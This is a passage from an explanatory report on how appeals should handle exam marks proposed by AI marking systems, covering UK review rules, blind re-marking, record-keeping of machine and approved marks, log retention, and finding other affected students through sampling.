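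One difficulty is that the present review system assumes a person marked the work. Under Ofqual's rules for GCSEs and A levels, the reviewer must not have marked that student's work before, and can change a mark only to correct a marking error. A mark counts as an error if nobody could reasonably have given it, for example because the examiner missed a page or exercised academic judgement unreasonably. The reviewer may not replace one reasonable mark with another, so students can't get a better mark simply by asking for a different examiner. But if a machine proposed the mark and nobody read the work, the reviewer has no academic judgement to assess.

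The rule also fails to correct a machine that is slightly too harsh on everyone. Suppose a machine gives 200 students two marks too few on an essay out of 20, and the tolerance is two marks. One student, who got 11, asks for a review. The reviewer thinks the essay deserves 13, but the difference is within the tolerance, so the 11 stands. The other 199 could request reviews and lose in the same way. With human examiners, a student has some chance of getting a generous one, but here every student loses two marks.

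An appeal against a machine mark needs a full human mark from someone who had no part in the original decision. That person should mark the work before seeing the machine's mark or the approved one, because either could influence their judgement. The appeals office can then compare the three marks and apply whatever tolerance its rules allow. If nobody read the work originally, there is a good case for using the new mark, since the student has not yet had the human judgement that the tolerance is meant to protect.

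### The record of both marks

The appeals office needs both the machine's original mark and the approved one, because together they show where an error probably began. In these examples, the essay is marked out of 20, and the new marker doesn't see the earlier marks.

| Machine mark | Approved mark | Fresh mark | Likely source of the error | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | The machine, and a review that missed it | Other scripts marked by the same version, and others approved by the same reviewer |
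| 10 | 12 | 15 | The machine, and a reviewer who corrected it only partly | The same, including marks that the reviewer changed |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | The reviewer | Other marks that the reviewer changed |
| 13 | 13 | 15 | Unclear from one script | The average gap over a sample of scripts |

If the platform had kept only the approved mark in the second row, the machine's error would have looked like three marks instead of five. In the third row, staff might have suspected an error even though the machine was right.

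Students may be able to obtain part of this record themselves. UK data protection law entitles exam candidates to their marks and the examiner's comments, but not to a copy of their answers. A machine's mark and written justification would presumably count too. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, people will also have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that harm them. A model's written justification would be a poor substitute for that explanation, since it may not reflect how the model arrived at the mark.

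The institution also has to keep the record long enough for a complaint. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. A student in England or Wales normally has 12 months from the end of a university's own appeals process to complain to the OIA. A university that kept its logs for only six months could delete them before the OIA asked who or what had decided the mark.

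### Finding the other affected students

Correcting only the mark of the student who appealed is not enough if the cause of the error affected others. If an appeal reveals a failure in the assessment process, Ofqual's general conditions already require the exam board to take all reasonable steps to identify other affected learners, correct or mitigate the effect on them, and stop the failure from happening again. In Massachusetts, a query about a few essays at one school led to the correction of about 1,400.

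When an appeal uncovers a human examiner's error, the search for other affected scripts usually begins with those the same examiner marked. If a machine made the error, the same version may have marked every script, so the board has to narrow the search in other ways. For example, if the machine misapplied one criterion, staff can look for students who lost marks on it. Audit logs help only if they record which model, prompt and rubric produced each mark.

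When nobody can explain the error, a random sample can show how widespread it is. Suppose people mark 30 randomly chosen scripts without seeing the earlier marks, and find that the approved marks are too low by an average of 1.9 marks, with a standard deviation of about two marks. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about 1.2 to 2.6 marks. This is strong evidence that the machine is too harsh across the whole exam, even though most of the 30 students might lose an individual appeal under a two-mark tolerance. The board could then add marks to everyone's total if the error is about the same for all students, or have people mark the scripts again if it is not.

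An error may also have helped some students. If the sample shows that the machine marked long essays too high, correcting every mark would lower the results of students who never appealed and who may already have used those results to get a university place. Leaving the marks alone would be unfair to students who wrote shorter essays. A board or university that uses machine marks should decide whether it will correct such errors or let the marks stand, and tell students, before it releases any results.
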